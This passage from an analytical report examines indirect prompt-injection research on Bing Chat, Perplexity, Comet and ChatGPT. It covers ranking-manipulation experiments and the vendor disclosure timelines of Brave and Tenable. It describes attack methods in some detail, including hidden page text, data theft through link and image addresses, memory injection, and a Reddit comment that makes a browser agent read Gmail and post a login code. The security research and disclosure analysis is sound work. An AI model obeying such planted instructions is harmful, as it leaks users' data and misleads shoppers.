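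The attacks may have been fairly reliable. The team found that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little care the task needed. The attacks often succeeded in all three of Bing Chat's modes. Other people also succeeded with the same method. Roman Semenov modified the demonstration so that Bing Chat told the user to open their bank's website and guided them through a transaction. In May, TechRadar's *ChatGPT could be a security nightmare waiting to happen* described Bring Sydney Back, a website by a developer named Giardina that restored the chatbot's Sydney persona for anyone who opened the site in Edge with the sidebar on.

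The evidence that people would fall for these attacks is much weaker, because the researchers played the victims themselves. They acknowledge that some of Bing Chat's false answers were hard to believe and that some of its attempts to get personal details were blatant. Getting the model to ask for a credit card number does not show that a user would provide it.

### Six kinds of threat

Greshake and colleagues sorted the dangers by the attacker's goal, because they expected techniques to change faster than goals. The table matches their six categories with the products they tested. The last column covers a chatbot that can search the web and talk to its user but cannot send email, run programs or keep a memory between conversations.

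| Threat | What the team demonstrated | Tested on | Possible if the chatbot can only search and talk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Getting a user's name and sending it out in a link | Bing Chat and an imitation | Yes |
| Fraud | A false prize with a login link | Bing Chat | Yes |
| Malware | Links to harmful sites | Bing Chat | Yes |
| Malware | An email that copies itself | Imitation | No |
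| Intrusion | Remote control and reinfection from memory | Imitation | Remote control only, within one conversation |
| Intrusion | Altered code suggestions | GitHub Copilot | No |
| Manipulated content | False or biased answers, hidden sources, covert advertising | Bing Chat | Yes |
| Availability | Delays, failed searches, useless answers | Bing Chat | Yes |

Most of the categories apply even to the limited chatbot. It has no access to a mailbox or a password, but it can ask the user for information and could send the answer out through a search query or link. Remote control is a borderline case because a model that searches in several rounds could look up a keyword before each reply and find new instructions from the attacker, but it would stop doing so once the conversation ended.

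David C's later advice to limit what a confused model can do would prevent the worm and the memory attack. It would do little about manipulated content, because the product is meant to answer questions from web pages.

### Releasing the prompts

The team published almost everything. It put the code for the February experiments on GitHub with the first version of the paper, then added an appendix to the revision with the Bing Chat prompts and screenshots of the results. The licence for the repository, *llm-security* by greshake (2023), lets anyone reuse the code. Both times, Greshake and colleagues said they were publishing the material to foster research.

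The researchers deliberately gave no examples of automated defamation, in which a planted page makes a chatbot spread lies about a named person, because they considered the subject too sensitive. The omission cannot have protected many people, because the appendix contains prompts for false summaries on other subjects.

In their ethics statement, they said they had informed OpenAI and Microsoft, but questioned whether there was a vulnerability to report at all. Everybody already knew that prompts could steer a language model, so they called it "a grey area" whether a new way to deliver a prompt was an undiscovered flaw. Given ten years of experience with attacks on machine learning, they also doubted that a clear-cut defence would come soon. One reason they gave for publishing immediately was that companies were adding language models to products so fast that far more people would soon be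 at risk.

Unlike in coordinated disclosure, the first paper came out before the vendors were told. Greshake, Endres and colleagues state in *Compromising LLMs*, the slides for a talk at the Black Hat security conference, that the attacks were still speculative at that point. They informed OpenAI, Microsoft and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) once they realised that the attacks worked on Bing. They don't say when this was, but they got access to Bing Chat only after 23 February. The demonstration was on the web by 1 March, when Willison (2023) called it "a really clever attack" in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, so Microsoft could have had at most six days' warning of the working attack.

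More time might have allowed Microsoft to restrict the sidebar, which was still in preview versions of Edge, but it would not have changed the underlying weakness. The February paper had already made the general idea public. The researchers could hardly have reported a Bing flaw then, because they had no access to Bing and had attacked only their own software.

The case for printing the exact prompts is less clear. If a prompt usually works on the first attempt, attackers and researchers can easily write their own, so neither gains much from a published copy. A better argument is that different groups can use the same prompts and imitation products to test a new model or a proposed defence and compare their results. The team designed the imitations so that users could swap in other models. For comparing results, they were more useful than the Bing Chat prompts, which people could try only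 on a product that Microsoft was changing daily. By October 2024, GitHub users had made 120 copies of the repository for their own use and 1,819 had bookmarked it, but those numbers do not show whether users were working on defences, planning attacks or just curious.

Greshake and colleagues were more careful about where they tested, and they state that they put no prompts into public sources where other users could retrieve them. However, the demonstration website linked to the prepared page, so a visitor with the sidebar open could presumably have triggered the attack, at least for a while. The page seems to have done no harm, and anyone who visited it had probably come to read about the attack.

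On the page that explained the demonstration, Greshake displayed the injected text as a picture so that people could read it but Bing Chat could not read it and follow it by mistake. Vice's article quoted part of the injected text in ordinary type. Greshake later found that when Bing Chat retrieved the Vice article through a search, it began to imitate the attack that the article described. He wrote that the article contained no prompt injection and that he did not know why this happened. The quotation is an obvious possible cause, though a description of a chatbot in a role may have been enough for the model to continue in that role. Either way, the article had some of the attack's effect through search, a route that the researchers had declined to test.

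### How the companies and others responded

Microsoft told Vice in early March that it was aware of the report and was "taking appropriate action to help protect customers". It added that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. This was true of the demonstration, but Microsoft did not address the search route. OpenAI did not reply to Vice.

By 21 March Microsoft had stopped Bing Chat from reading any page on github.io, the domain that hosted the demonstration. Microsoft did not explain the block to Greshake. It was much like the response to Liu's first prompt a month earlier. The demonstration still worked if a user downloaded the page and opened it from their own disk.

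Microsoft's April description of the product lists some broader protections against material such as violence or hate speech, including classifiers that flag harmful content in search queries, chat prompts and generated answers, and content filters on search results. A sentence that tells a chatbot to ask for the user's name contains no such material, so it would not meet a filter's criteria for removal. In August Koltermann wrote that the companies had been unable to fix the vulnerabilities fully because of their complexity.

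Greshake and colleagues were also not optimistic about better filters. One popular proposal was to have a second model inspect each page before the chatbot reads it. They argued that a weak model would miss an instruction the attacker had encoded, while a model strong enough to decode it might also follow it. Buono's attack on a detector in 2022 had already shown the second problem on a small scale. By the time of the Black Hat talk, the team's slides stated that "there can be no mitigation". Their paper says more cautiously that it is "hard to imagine a foolproof solution" and that the reliability of partial defences needed study. The evidence supported only the cautious version, since the team had tested few defences apart from those already in Bing Chat.

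Governments and standards bodies took up the work within months. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), an official warning first issued in German on 18 July, BSI credited the February paper as the first academic discussion of the problem. BSI had reproduced some of the published examples. It found no reliable protection that did not severely limit what the software could do, and advised developers to require human approval before a model takes a critical step. It also warned that a manipulated chatbot might argue convincingly for that approval.

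BSI issued the warning because companies were rapidly building language models into their products and people were increasingly posting working attacks on the internet. Publishing attacks had thus helped prompt official advice for developers, partly by making the danger worse or at least more visible. BSI did not distinguish between these two effects in the warning.

It also quotes a 13 June statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that a demonstration had shown how untrusted data from a tool could make a model perform unintended actions. OpenAI recommended that developers use only trusted tools and ask users to confirm important steps. The first recommendation is of little use for web search, because even a trustworthy search tool returns pages written by strangers.

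The attack also entered the reference lists that security teams use. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common software flaws, placed prompt injection first in its list for language models. In lecture slides, Endres claims that this ranking rests on the group's research and notes that Greshake helped to write the list. A public catalogue, PromptRiskDB's *Indirect Prompt Injection Threats*, records the Bing Chat demonstration as an exercise by researchers and does not link it to any entry in the standard register of known software vulnerabilities. Such entries normally cover a flaw in a particular product, whereas this flaw affected every model that read untrusted text.

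In mid-2024, Microsoft added a rule against prompt injection to Bing's guidelines for website owners, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) reported. A site that attempts prompt injection against Bing's language models can drop in the rankings or disappear from Bing's results. Search Engine Journal later wrote that a brief mention at the end of the guidelines had grown into a full section on prompt injection and the manipulation of AI answers. The rule might deter a shop that depends on visitors from Bing, but it would do little to stop a fraudster who can register a new domain, and it does not cover a page that the victim opens directly in the browser.

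## Websites that steer a chatbot's recommendations, 2024

A shop may plant a web page just to get a search chatbot to recommend its products. If the chatbot praises the shop's camera over a better one, the user loses no data, and the answer and its citations look ordinary. The harm in each conversation is small, but almost every business with a website would like chatbots to recommend it, so far more people are tempted to try this attack than to steal passwords.

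Willison (2023) called the idea "search index poisoning" in *Prompt injection*, a post from April. His evidence was a single experiment by Mark Riedl, an academic who had added white text on a white background to his profile page, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Bing then described him as one. Riedl's page apparently reached the model through search, the route that Greshake's team had declined to test. Willison expected the same trick to appear on product pages, with hidden text asking any model that wrote a comparison to favour the product. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted the warning as *The game theory of prompt injections*, though the post contained no game theory.

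### Text optimised to sell a coffee machine

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024), Kumar and Lakkaraju invented ten coffee machines and asked Llama-2, an open model from Meta, to recommend an affordable one. They gave the model a short entry for each machine, with its price and customer rating. The ColdBrew Master, which cost $199, almost never appeared in the answers.

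Kumar and Lakkaraju then added a string of characters to the ColdBrew Master's entry. The string began as a row of asterisks. At each step, an algorithm replaced one token with another that looked likely to make the model list the ColdBrew Master first. It chose replacements using the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output. The finished string looked like nonsense to a human reader. After 100 steps, the model listed the machine first, though it had previously left it out of its recommendations.

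They compared answers with and without the string in 200 runs. The string usually put the ColdBrew Master first as long as the ten products stayed in the same order. When the order varied, it raised the machine's rank in only about 40 percent of runs and made no difference in nearly all the rest. For a second machine, which cost $89 and usually ranked second already, the string lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. Shuffling the products during the optimisation made the strings much more reliable for both machines.

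The method needs access to a model's internals, which a seller does not have for a commercial chatbot. Kumar and Lakkaraju note that other researchers had transferred similar strings from open models to GPT-4, but they did not try this or test a live search engine. Their experiment does show that a seller's text can override a buyer's explicit request for something cheap.

### Real product pages

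In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) used manufacturers' pages for real products and wrote their attacks in readable English. They chose 50 kinds of product, from shampoo to lawn mowers, with eight brands of each. For each kind, they put the eight pages in a model's context, asked for recommendations, and scored each product by its place in the answer, from eight points for first to one for last. They then tried to promote the product with the lowest average score.

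Another language model wrote several candidate attacks and tested each by getting two answers from the target model. It then kept the best and wrote variations on them until the promoted product averaged more than seven points or the search reached its limit. The table gives the average result over the 50 promoted products.

| Model | Average gain in points | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
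| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54% |

In a separate experiment, Pfrommer and colleagues swapped product names between pages and found that GPT-4 Turbo's ranking depended heavily on the name and very little on the page. Yet one added paragraph moved the worst product up by about five places. The attacks mixed praise with orders to list the product first, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but the page's otherwise small influence suggests that the orders caused much of the rise.

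Perplexity offered developers Sonar Large Online, a model with web access. To attack it, the team put altered pages on its own server, repeated the injected text 15 times in each, and gave the model the addresses. They reused the attacks written for GPT-4 Turbo, so a seller who tuned an attack to Perplexity might have gained more than three places. On Perplexity's public website, they tested only a hand blender, in a few queries. Without the attack, Perplexity hesitated to choose from the pages in the query. With it, Perplexity consistently recommended the blender, and two answers repeated a sentence that the attack had dictated. Pfrommer and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal.

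### Fictional cameras on Bing and Perplexity

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, attacked two live products, Perplexity and Bing Copilot (formerly Bing Chat). They published 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news stories, some with instructions in tiny white text. The pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find, so the researchers named their own domain in each question. This kept the attacks away from real shoppers, but it also made the questions unlike those a shopper would normally ask.

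When Bing was asked about two similar cameras and neither page contained an attack, it always recommended both. When one page contained an injection, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as its rival. The attacker's camera was already in every answer before the attack, so its advantage came entirely from Bing recommending the rival less often. The rival must have appeared in at most 40 percent of the answers.

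The invented cameras, which had no reputation, then competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0 percent of the time without an injection and 59.4 percent of the time with an injected paragraph of hidden text, against 57.9 percent for the real cameras.

Nestaas and colleagues give the number of trials for only one experiment, the one closest to normal use. Their laboratory's GitHub page already ranked near the top for questions about the laboratory. They added a footnote telling models to call this page the only reliable source and to ignore the laboratory's official website. They then asked three models on Perplexity about the laboratory, ten times each, without naming a domain. The models read the GitHub page in 23 of the 30 runs and repeated the claim in all 23. In 17 of them, the answer did not cite the official website. Claude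 3 Opus cited the official website more often than the other models did, mostly to warn that it could not be trusted. Bing Copilot also favoured the GitHub page in all five runs.

That experiment tested attacks delivered through search results on live products, and the victim only had to ask a question. An attacker's page might not need to rank highly. Nestaas and colleagues tried a set of popular topics and found that in half of the searches, Bing Copilot read at least one page ranked below tenth place, too low to appear on the first page of results.

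The attack could also be on somebody else's page. Nestaas and colleagues put an instruction on one page to promote a fictional newspaper whose articles appeared on other pages. On Bing this worked at most 25 percent of the time, compared with 95 to 100 percent for direct attacks on products. But in 80 percent of the successes, Bing did not mention the page with the instruction. A seller could therefore put the attack on a page with no visible link to the shop and deny involvement. The same method can discredit a competitor, and the researchers say traditional search optimisation offers no clear way to do this.

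### Two sellers and one chatbot

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, make equally good cameras, and 100 people ask a chatbot which camera to buy. The chatbot may recommend both, one or neither in each answer. The invented numbers below show how many answers recommend each company, with Alder's first.

| | Birch does not inject | Birch injects |
|---|---|---|
| Alder does not inject | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
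| Alder injects | 80, 20 | 40, 40 |

Injecting raises Alder's total from 60 recommendations to 80 if Birch stays honest, and from 20 to 40 if Birch also injects. Alder gains 20 either way, and Birch faces the same choice. Both therefore inject and end up with 40 each, when they could have had 60 each by staying honest. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each seller does best by injecting alone, second best when both stay honest, third best when both inject, and worst as the only honest seller.

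Nestaas and colleagues tested a version with four sellers by asking Bing and Perplexity to choose among their invented products and varying how many of the pages contained an attack. An honest seller could gain recommendations by attacking, however many others already were. When all four attacked, each did worse than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, which Perplexity offered as an option, often refused to recommend anything after reading several attacks. The experiment supports both halves of the argument, though the size of the loss varied between models. The experiments in the other two papers never had more than one seller attacking at a time, so they provide no evidence for or against the argument.

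The evidence covers only recommendations, a proxy for sales. In the two-camera test, the attacker's camera already appeared in every answer, so its owner gained only if removing the rival brought in more customers. That seems likely, but nobody measured whether it happened.

The table also assumes that injection carries no penalty. If a search engine removes offenders from its results, and the expected loss exceeds 20 recommendations, neither Alder nor Birch has a reason to inject. Repeated choices can also keep sellers honest. Suppose the sellers face the same choice every month and value a recommendation next month at a fraction *d* of one today. Each stays honest until the other injects, and then injects forever. Staying honest is worth 60/(1 − *d*) to each seller, while injecting is worth 80 in the first month and 40 in every later month, or 80 + 40*d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Honesty does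 at least as well when *d* is one half or more, so two patient sellers could both remain honest.

But each seller has to notice when the other cheats, which is difficult when the text is invisible or on a third party's page. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) develops a fuller model of this kind, in which attacks cost money and sometimes fail, and the market shrinks as users lose trust. In this model, cooperation between sellers lasts under some conditions and breaks down under others, so a single-round prisoner's dilemma is not enough to predict what a real market will do.

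### The *Guardian* tests ChatGPT search

*ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show* (Evershed, 2024) reported on 24 December how the *Guardian* had tested the search tool that OpenAI had recently given ChatGPT's paying customers. The newspaper built a fake product page for a camera, gave ChatGPT the page's address and asked whether the camera was worth buying. When the page had no hidden text, the answer was positive but balanced and mentioned features that some people might dislike. When hidden text told ChatGPT to give a favourable review, the answer was always entirely positive, even if the page contained negative reviews.

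In the comparison Evershed describes, ChatGPT's assessment of a camera was already positive, and the hidden text removed its caveats. The version with bad reviews is more worrying because the instructions seem to have overridden the evidence on the page. However, Evershed does not report how ChatGPT assessed that version without the hidden text, so the size of the change is unknown. ChatGPT also didn't have to find the page, so the comparison tested only how it handled a page it was given, much like Greshake's work with the Edge sidebar.

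In another test, the hidden text contained only glowing fake reviews and no instructions. The reviews also influenced ChatGPT's summary. The trade publication Search Engine Journal reported this result near the top of its article *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions*.

OpenAI did not respond on the record to the newspaper's detailed questions. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation*, the company did not comment on the specific case but said it had measures in place. Jacob Larsen, a security researcher whom Evershed interviewed, saw a "high risk" of deceptive websites if OpenAI released the tool to everybody as it was, but he expected the company to test for such attacks first. Karsten Nohl of the security firm SR Labs thought the main problem was OpenAI's inexperience with search. Google and Microsoft had spent many years fighting people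 who manipulate search results.

Evershed also mentions that search engines have long penalised hidden text. These penalties, like Bing's rule against prompt injection, deter established shops more than throwaway sites.

### Where optimisation ends and injection begins

Search engine optimisation is the practice of making pages rank well. Search engines encourage some techniques, such as describing images clearly, and ban others, such as stuffing a page with repeated keywords. Text written for chatbots is harder to classify as acceptable or not. Nestaas and colleagues found that explicit instructions worked best on the search engines, but that greeting the chatbot and praising a product was sometimes enough. Using the same words as the user's request also helped, which is similar to the advice any optimisation consultant would give. When the injected text did this, the attacker's camera was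 the only one in the answer 36 percent of the time, compared with at most 9 percent otherwise.

A model that believes a false boast is still doing the job its developer intended, only with bad information, so the boast is not prompt injection. The damage to the user may be just as great:

| Text on the product page | Instructs the model? | Can shoppers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate description in the words customers search for | No | Yes |
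| A false claim to be the best and cheapest | No | Yes |
| Hidden fake reviews, as in the *Guardian*'s test | No | No |
| Hidden orders to recommend only this product | Yes | No |

*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that adding a short claim that a product had sold more than 50,000 units lowered the accuracy of shopping recommendations by 18.5 to 24.5 percent across the models tested. Such claims are common in shops' ordinary marketing to human customers, and some are true.

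Researchers who build detectors have to decide what counts as manipulation. *GEO-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for ranking manipulation, instructs a language model to judge whether a text aims to influence an AI ranking system or to describe the item to a human reader. Its examples of manipulation include orders to the AI and garbled strings, but also exaggerated promotional claims that do not inform a buyer. Much ordinary advertising would also meet that last description. One of the attacks in the benchmark uses a model to write up to 60 words of natural sales copy, with no orders to the AI and without words such as "best" or "recommend". A human copywriter could have written the same text, so the judge has to guess its purpose. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) also aims to produce text that reads naturally and is hard to flag, unlike the nonsense text used to promote the ColdBrew Master.

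It is easier to check whether a page addresses the model and whether it hides text from visitors. A rule based on those two features would catch Riedl's joke and the *Guardian*'s fake reviews. It would miss a visible lie, which only someone who knows the product can identify. Nestaas and colleagues point out that a defence against injected instructions might miss it too.

### Later measurements

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, compared instructions with plain claims on two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They saved the pages each model found when asked to recommend real businesses, then let another model edit one page to promote a chosen business. The editing model had up to 20 attempts with each of 23 techniques. The chosen business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. When the team repeated the successful edits in fresh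 sessions, it came first again about 80 percent of the time.

Ready-made lists with a business at the top and false claims about its ranking generally worked better than instructions to the chatbot, though the difference depended on the model. Nestaas and colleagues had found the reverse on the search engines of 2024. Training models to resist injected instructions could explain the change, but this is a guess because the two teams used different models and methods.

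Caville and colleagues gave the models the same saved pages in the same order each time, rather than using live search, so that only the edit could change the ranking. They chose Anthropic's models because the interfaces from OpenAI and Google did not let them capture the text of a page and also return it as a search result. They also cite recent work in which attacks succeeded when researchers gave the text directly to a model, but failed to reach the model through a real search system. By their account, *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found that one website's gains from optimising for chatbots may not last when several websites do it at once, which fits the story of Alder and Birch.

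The evidence from live systems is more anecdotal. In the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), a reporter describes publishing a page that ranked him first among technology journalists at competitive hot-dog eating, citing a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers in Google Search all repeated the claim. The claim was easy to plant, since presumably no other page ranked journalists by hot-dog eating. Still, the page reached the chatbots through live search, without any help from the person asking.

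Larger live studies are feasible. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) sent 117 shopping questions three times each to the public websites of ChatGPT and Gemini, the developer versions of both, and Google Search. It recorded everyday recommendations and planted no pages. A similar study with planted pages could measure the success rates that the *Guardian* and the BBC did not report, but the pages would have to rank for real questions, and real shoppers might then read the results.

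### How much each publication disclosed

The newspaper gave readers far less to work with than the academics did:

| Publication | Material for repeating the test | Contact with vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju | Code and an example of the optimised string | None mentioned |
| Pfrommer and colleagues | Code, product pages and sample attacks | None mentioned in the ethics section |
| Nestaas and colleagues | Sample attacks, question templates and answers | Report in March 2024, then a 90-day wait |
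| Evershed | A general description | Detailed questions to OpenAI |

A researcher could use the academic material to check the results, at least until the products changed. Nestaas and colleagues warn that their results were already out of date when published, because Bing Copilot began processing their pages differently on 11 April 2024 and the same code no longer gave the same results. Evershed's readers can't tell how many answers "always" covered. Leaving out the hidden text probably protected few people, as with Rehberger's screenshot of the ChatGPT plugin attack. The lack of detail may also have made the story easier to misreport. Digital Watch presented the test Evershed described as the first proof of such manipulation on a live AI search tool, six months after Nestaas and colleagues had published their own.

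Kumar and Lakkaraju attached a disclaimer that discouraged misuse. Pfrommer and colleagues argued that a bad shopping recommendation does less harm than the content people get from jailbreaks, and that someone with money at stake would have found the attack anyway. Of the three academic groups, only Nestaas and colleagues described reporting their attack privately to companies. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said it was building more protections. Nestaas and colleagues probably warned OpenAI too, since they had also attacked plugins for GPT-4. If so, OpenAI's new search tool still followed hidden instructions nine months after the warning.

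On 23 December, the day before the *Guardian*'s article appeared, the security firm Tenable (2025) asked for a contact to whom it could privately report a related flaw. In its advisory, Tenable acknowledges the article and notes that it came out during the disclosure window.

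## Flaws in AI browsers and search assistants reported before publication, 2025 and 2026

By 2025, an injected instruction could steal from a search assistant's users as well as make the assistant recommend the wrong camera. ChatGPT kept facts about its users from one conversation to the next. Perplexity had released Comet, an AI browser, meaning a browser whose built-in model reads pages and can act on them for the user. The researchers who found the flaws below reported them to the vendors first and recorded the dates, so readers can check what the vendors did before publication.

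### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together let an attacker steal data from an AI assistant's user: reading private data, taking in text that an attacker may have written, and sending information to the outside world.

Suppose someone's assistant can read her email, and she asks it about ticket prices at the Harwick Steam Museum. A planted page instructs the assistant to find the latest login code in her inbox and open a web address that ends with that code. The attacker's server logs every address that anyone requests, so the attacker can read the code there. Taking away any one of the three abilities prevents this theft:

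| What the assistant lacks | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|
| Private data | Mislead the user, or trick her into typing something private |
| Text from strangers | Nothing by this route, because the instruction never reaches the model |
| A way to send data out | Mislead the user, though any data the model finds stays in the conversation |

The list covers theft only. An assistant that can delete files or spend money can do harm without sending any data out.

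A search assistant has to read strangers' pages, so its designers can restrict only its access to private data and its ability to send data out. Sending is hard to restrict because an assistant can leak data just by loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. Willison lists 14 earlier examples of such flaws, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. He writes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. He is much more sceptical of products that promise to detect 95 percent of attacks. If a planted page had a 5 percent chance of working each time, and 1,000 people asked an assistant to summarise it, the attacker would still steal data from about 50 of them.

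### A Reddit comment that could operate a browser

Brave, a browser company then developing its own assistant, Leo, examined some rival products in July 2025. Its engineer Artem Chaikin found that Comet gave its model part of a web page along with the user's request, without separating the two. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack that began with a request for a summary.

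A user opens a Reddit discussion and clicks the Comet browser's button for summarising the page. One comment contains instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader chooses to see it. Comet's assistant reads the instructions and follows them without any further action from the user. It copies the email address from the user's Perplexity account page and asks Perplexity to send a login code to that address. It then opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code. Finally, it posts the email address and the code as a reply to the comment, where the attacker can use them to take over the Perplexity account.

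The same-origin policy, one of the oldest protections in browser security, stops code from one website from reading a user's data on another, so a script on Reddit can't read Gmail in the next tab. The policy did not apply to Comet's assistant, which acted as the user on every site where the user was logged in. The data also left through Reddit's ordinary reply box, so a filter for suspicious web addresses would have found none.

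Chaikin and Sahib warn that attackers could use the same method to reach bank accounts and saved passwords. They demonstrated it only on a Perplexity account and do not report how often it worked.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave finds the flaw and reports it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges the report and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
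| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | Brave's final test suggests that the flaw is fixed |
| 20 August | Brave publishes |
| After publication | Brave finds that the fix is still incomplete and reports it again |

Perplexity responded quickly, but its first fix was inadequate, and it might have stopped there if Brave had not retested. The 26 days before publication gave Perplexity time for at least one more fix. Brave then published a description of the attack, believing it no longer worked, and had to add a correction to the post.

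After a vendor patches an ordinary flaw, a tester can usually run the old attack again, and if it fails, that is evidence that the patch works. With prompt injection, a failed attack may show only that this wording no longer works. In 2023, Liu got past Microsoft's fix by rewording his request. Chaikin and Sahib do not say what they changed between the test of 13 August and the later ones, so it is unclear whether they found a new wording or a new route.

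Perplexity had also paid for private testing. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an attack that used two web pages. The first contained a forged user request that granted permission to share personal information with an outside site. The second relied on that permission to make the agent open Gmail, collect the emails and submit them to the attacker. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the same post that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch".

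Brave then found that a request for a summary could still send Comet's assistant into Gmail. Polley's statement and Brave's finding can both be true if Perplexity had blocked only the particular attacks in the audit, which is less than a customer would assume "closing the gaps" meant. Trail of Bits published its account in February 2026, almost seven months after Brave's report, so other browser makers could not learn from the audit while designing their own products.

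Brave reported another Comet flaw on 2 October and published it on 21 October. According to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, the instructions were in faint blue text on a yellow background, which people overlook in a screenshot. Text-recognition software could still read them, and Comet again passed the result to the model without separating it from the user's question. The August repairs had evidently not covered text in images.

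### What Brave gained by publishing

Chaikin and Sahib recommended four changes. A browser should mark page content as untrusted, check each action the model proposes against the user's request, and ask the user before any sensitive step, such as sending an email. It should also keep the mode in which an assistant can act separate from ordinary browsing, because summarising a Reddit discussion does not require access to the user's email. The last two changes would have interrupted the demonstration even if the model had followed all the instructions in the comment.

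In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib defends the decision to publish. He writes that Brave's work influenced how browser makers introduced these assistants, and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in ChatGPT Atlas, its own AI browser. Sahib has a stake in this claim because he co-wrote the disclosures and works for a competitor, and OpenAI could have decided without Brave's help to have Atlas ask users before sending an email. Still, a private report to Perplexity would not have reached OpenAI.

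The publicity probably taught attackers little, since the general method had already been public for more than two years. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, was not surprised that Brave had found serious vulnerabilities in Comet.

### Two models inside ChatGPT

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT, most of which the security firm had studied on GPT-4o. Tenable concluded from its experiments that ChatGPT used a second model, SearchGPT, to read web pages. A planted page could easily manipulate SearchGPT, but OpenAI had tried to protect private data by giving that model no access to the user's stored memories or earlier messages.

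The separation failed because SearchGPT's answer went back into the conversation. In one demonstration, the attacker leaves a comment on a blog post and the user asks ChatGPT to summarise the post. SearchGPT follows the instructions in the comment and ends its summary with instructions for ChatGPT. When the user sends another message, ChatGPT processes the whole conversation again and follows those instructions. A fault in how ChatGPT's website displayed code blocks let Tenable hide the instructions from the user.

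Unlike SearchGPT, ChatGPT had private data, which attackers usually tried to extract with Samoilenko's 2023 trick of putting the data in an image's address. OpenAI checked those addresses, which Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, had called a bit weird because the company could have blocked all images from outside sites instead. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) shows that the check failed because it approved every address at bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com links that forward visitors to the listed sites, so every site in Bing's index had an address that passed the check.

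An attacker could not change those links to include stolen text. Tenable got around this by having Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT then loaded the pages in the order that spelled out the data.

Another attack required the user only to ask a question. Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) describes websites that its researchers built on very narrow subjects, such as a made-up name for their own team. The sites identified OpenAI's software by technical details in its requests and sent the injected instruction only to that software, while human visitors got an ordinary page. Someone who asked ChatGPT about the subject got a manipulated answer. A user who opened the cited page to check would have found nothing wrong, even in its code.

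Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* (2025) describes how a planted comment could make ChatGPT store an instruction as a memory and so keep leaking data in later conversations. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated a similar attack in 2023 on a program they built.

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) describes the simplest attack. The victim clicks a link to ChatGPT's own website that has a prompt in the address, and ChatGPT submits the prompt automatically. Because the attacker's words arrive as the user's message, even a model that ignored all instructions in web pages would have followed them, and only a change to the website could fix the flaw.

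### Seven months of correspondence with OpenAI

| Flaw | Tenable's rating | Full report | Status when Tenable published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link check approves Bing addresses | Medium | 10 December 2024 | No fix |
| Manipulated search results | Medium | 30 December 2024 | No fix |
| Instructions stored as memories | Medium | 30 December 2024 | No fix |
| Prompt submitted by a link | High | 15 April 2025 | Second fix announced on 11 July 2025 |

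Tenable had trouble delivering two of the reports. It asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December and got an automatic reply pointing to Bugcrowd, the platform that ran OpenAI's rewards programme for reported flaws. On 30 December Tenable explained that it could not use the platform, and OpenAI replied that joining the programme was "the only way for us to assist you". Later that day an OpenAI employee confirmed that Tenable was already writing to the right address.

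Tenable sent the memory report the same day and asked for updates six times between 12 January and 16 March, but its timeline lists no replies. OpenAI did acknowledge the search results report on 13 January, and twice said it would ask the relevant teams for an update. Tenable published that advisory on 24 March, 84 days after the full report.

Tenable's wait did not lead to a fix for these three flaws before publication. Its silence also protected users only from attackers who had not read about similar ideas elsewhere. The *Guardian* published its test of ChatGPT search six days before Tenable sent its full report on the search flaw, and Rehberger published a similar way around the link check while Tenable was waiting for OpenAI.

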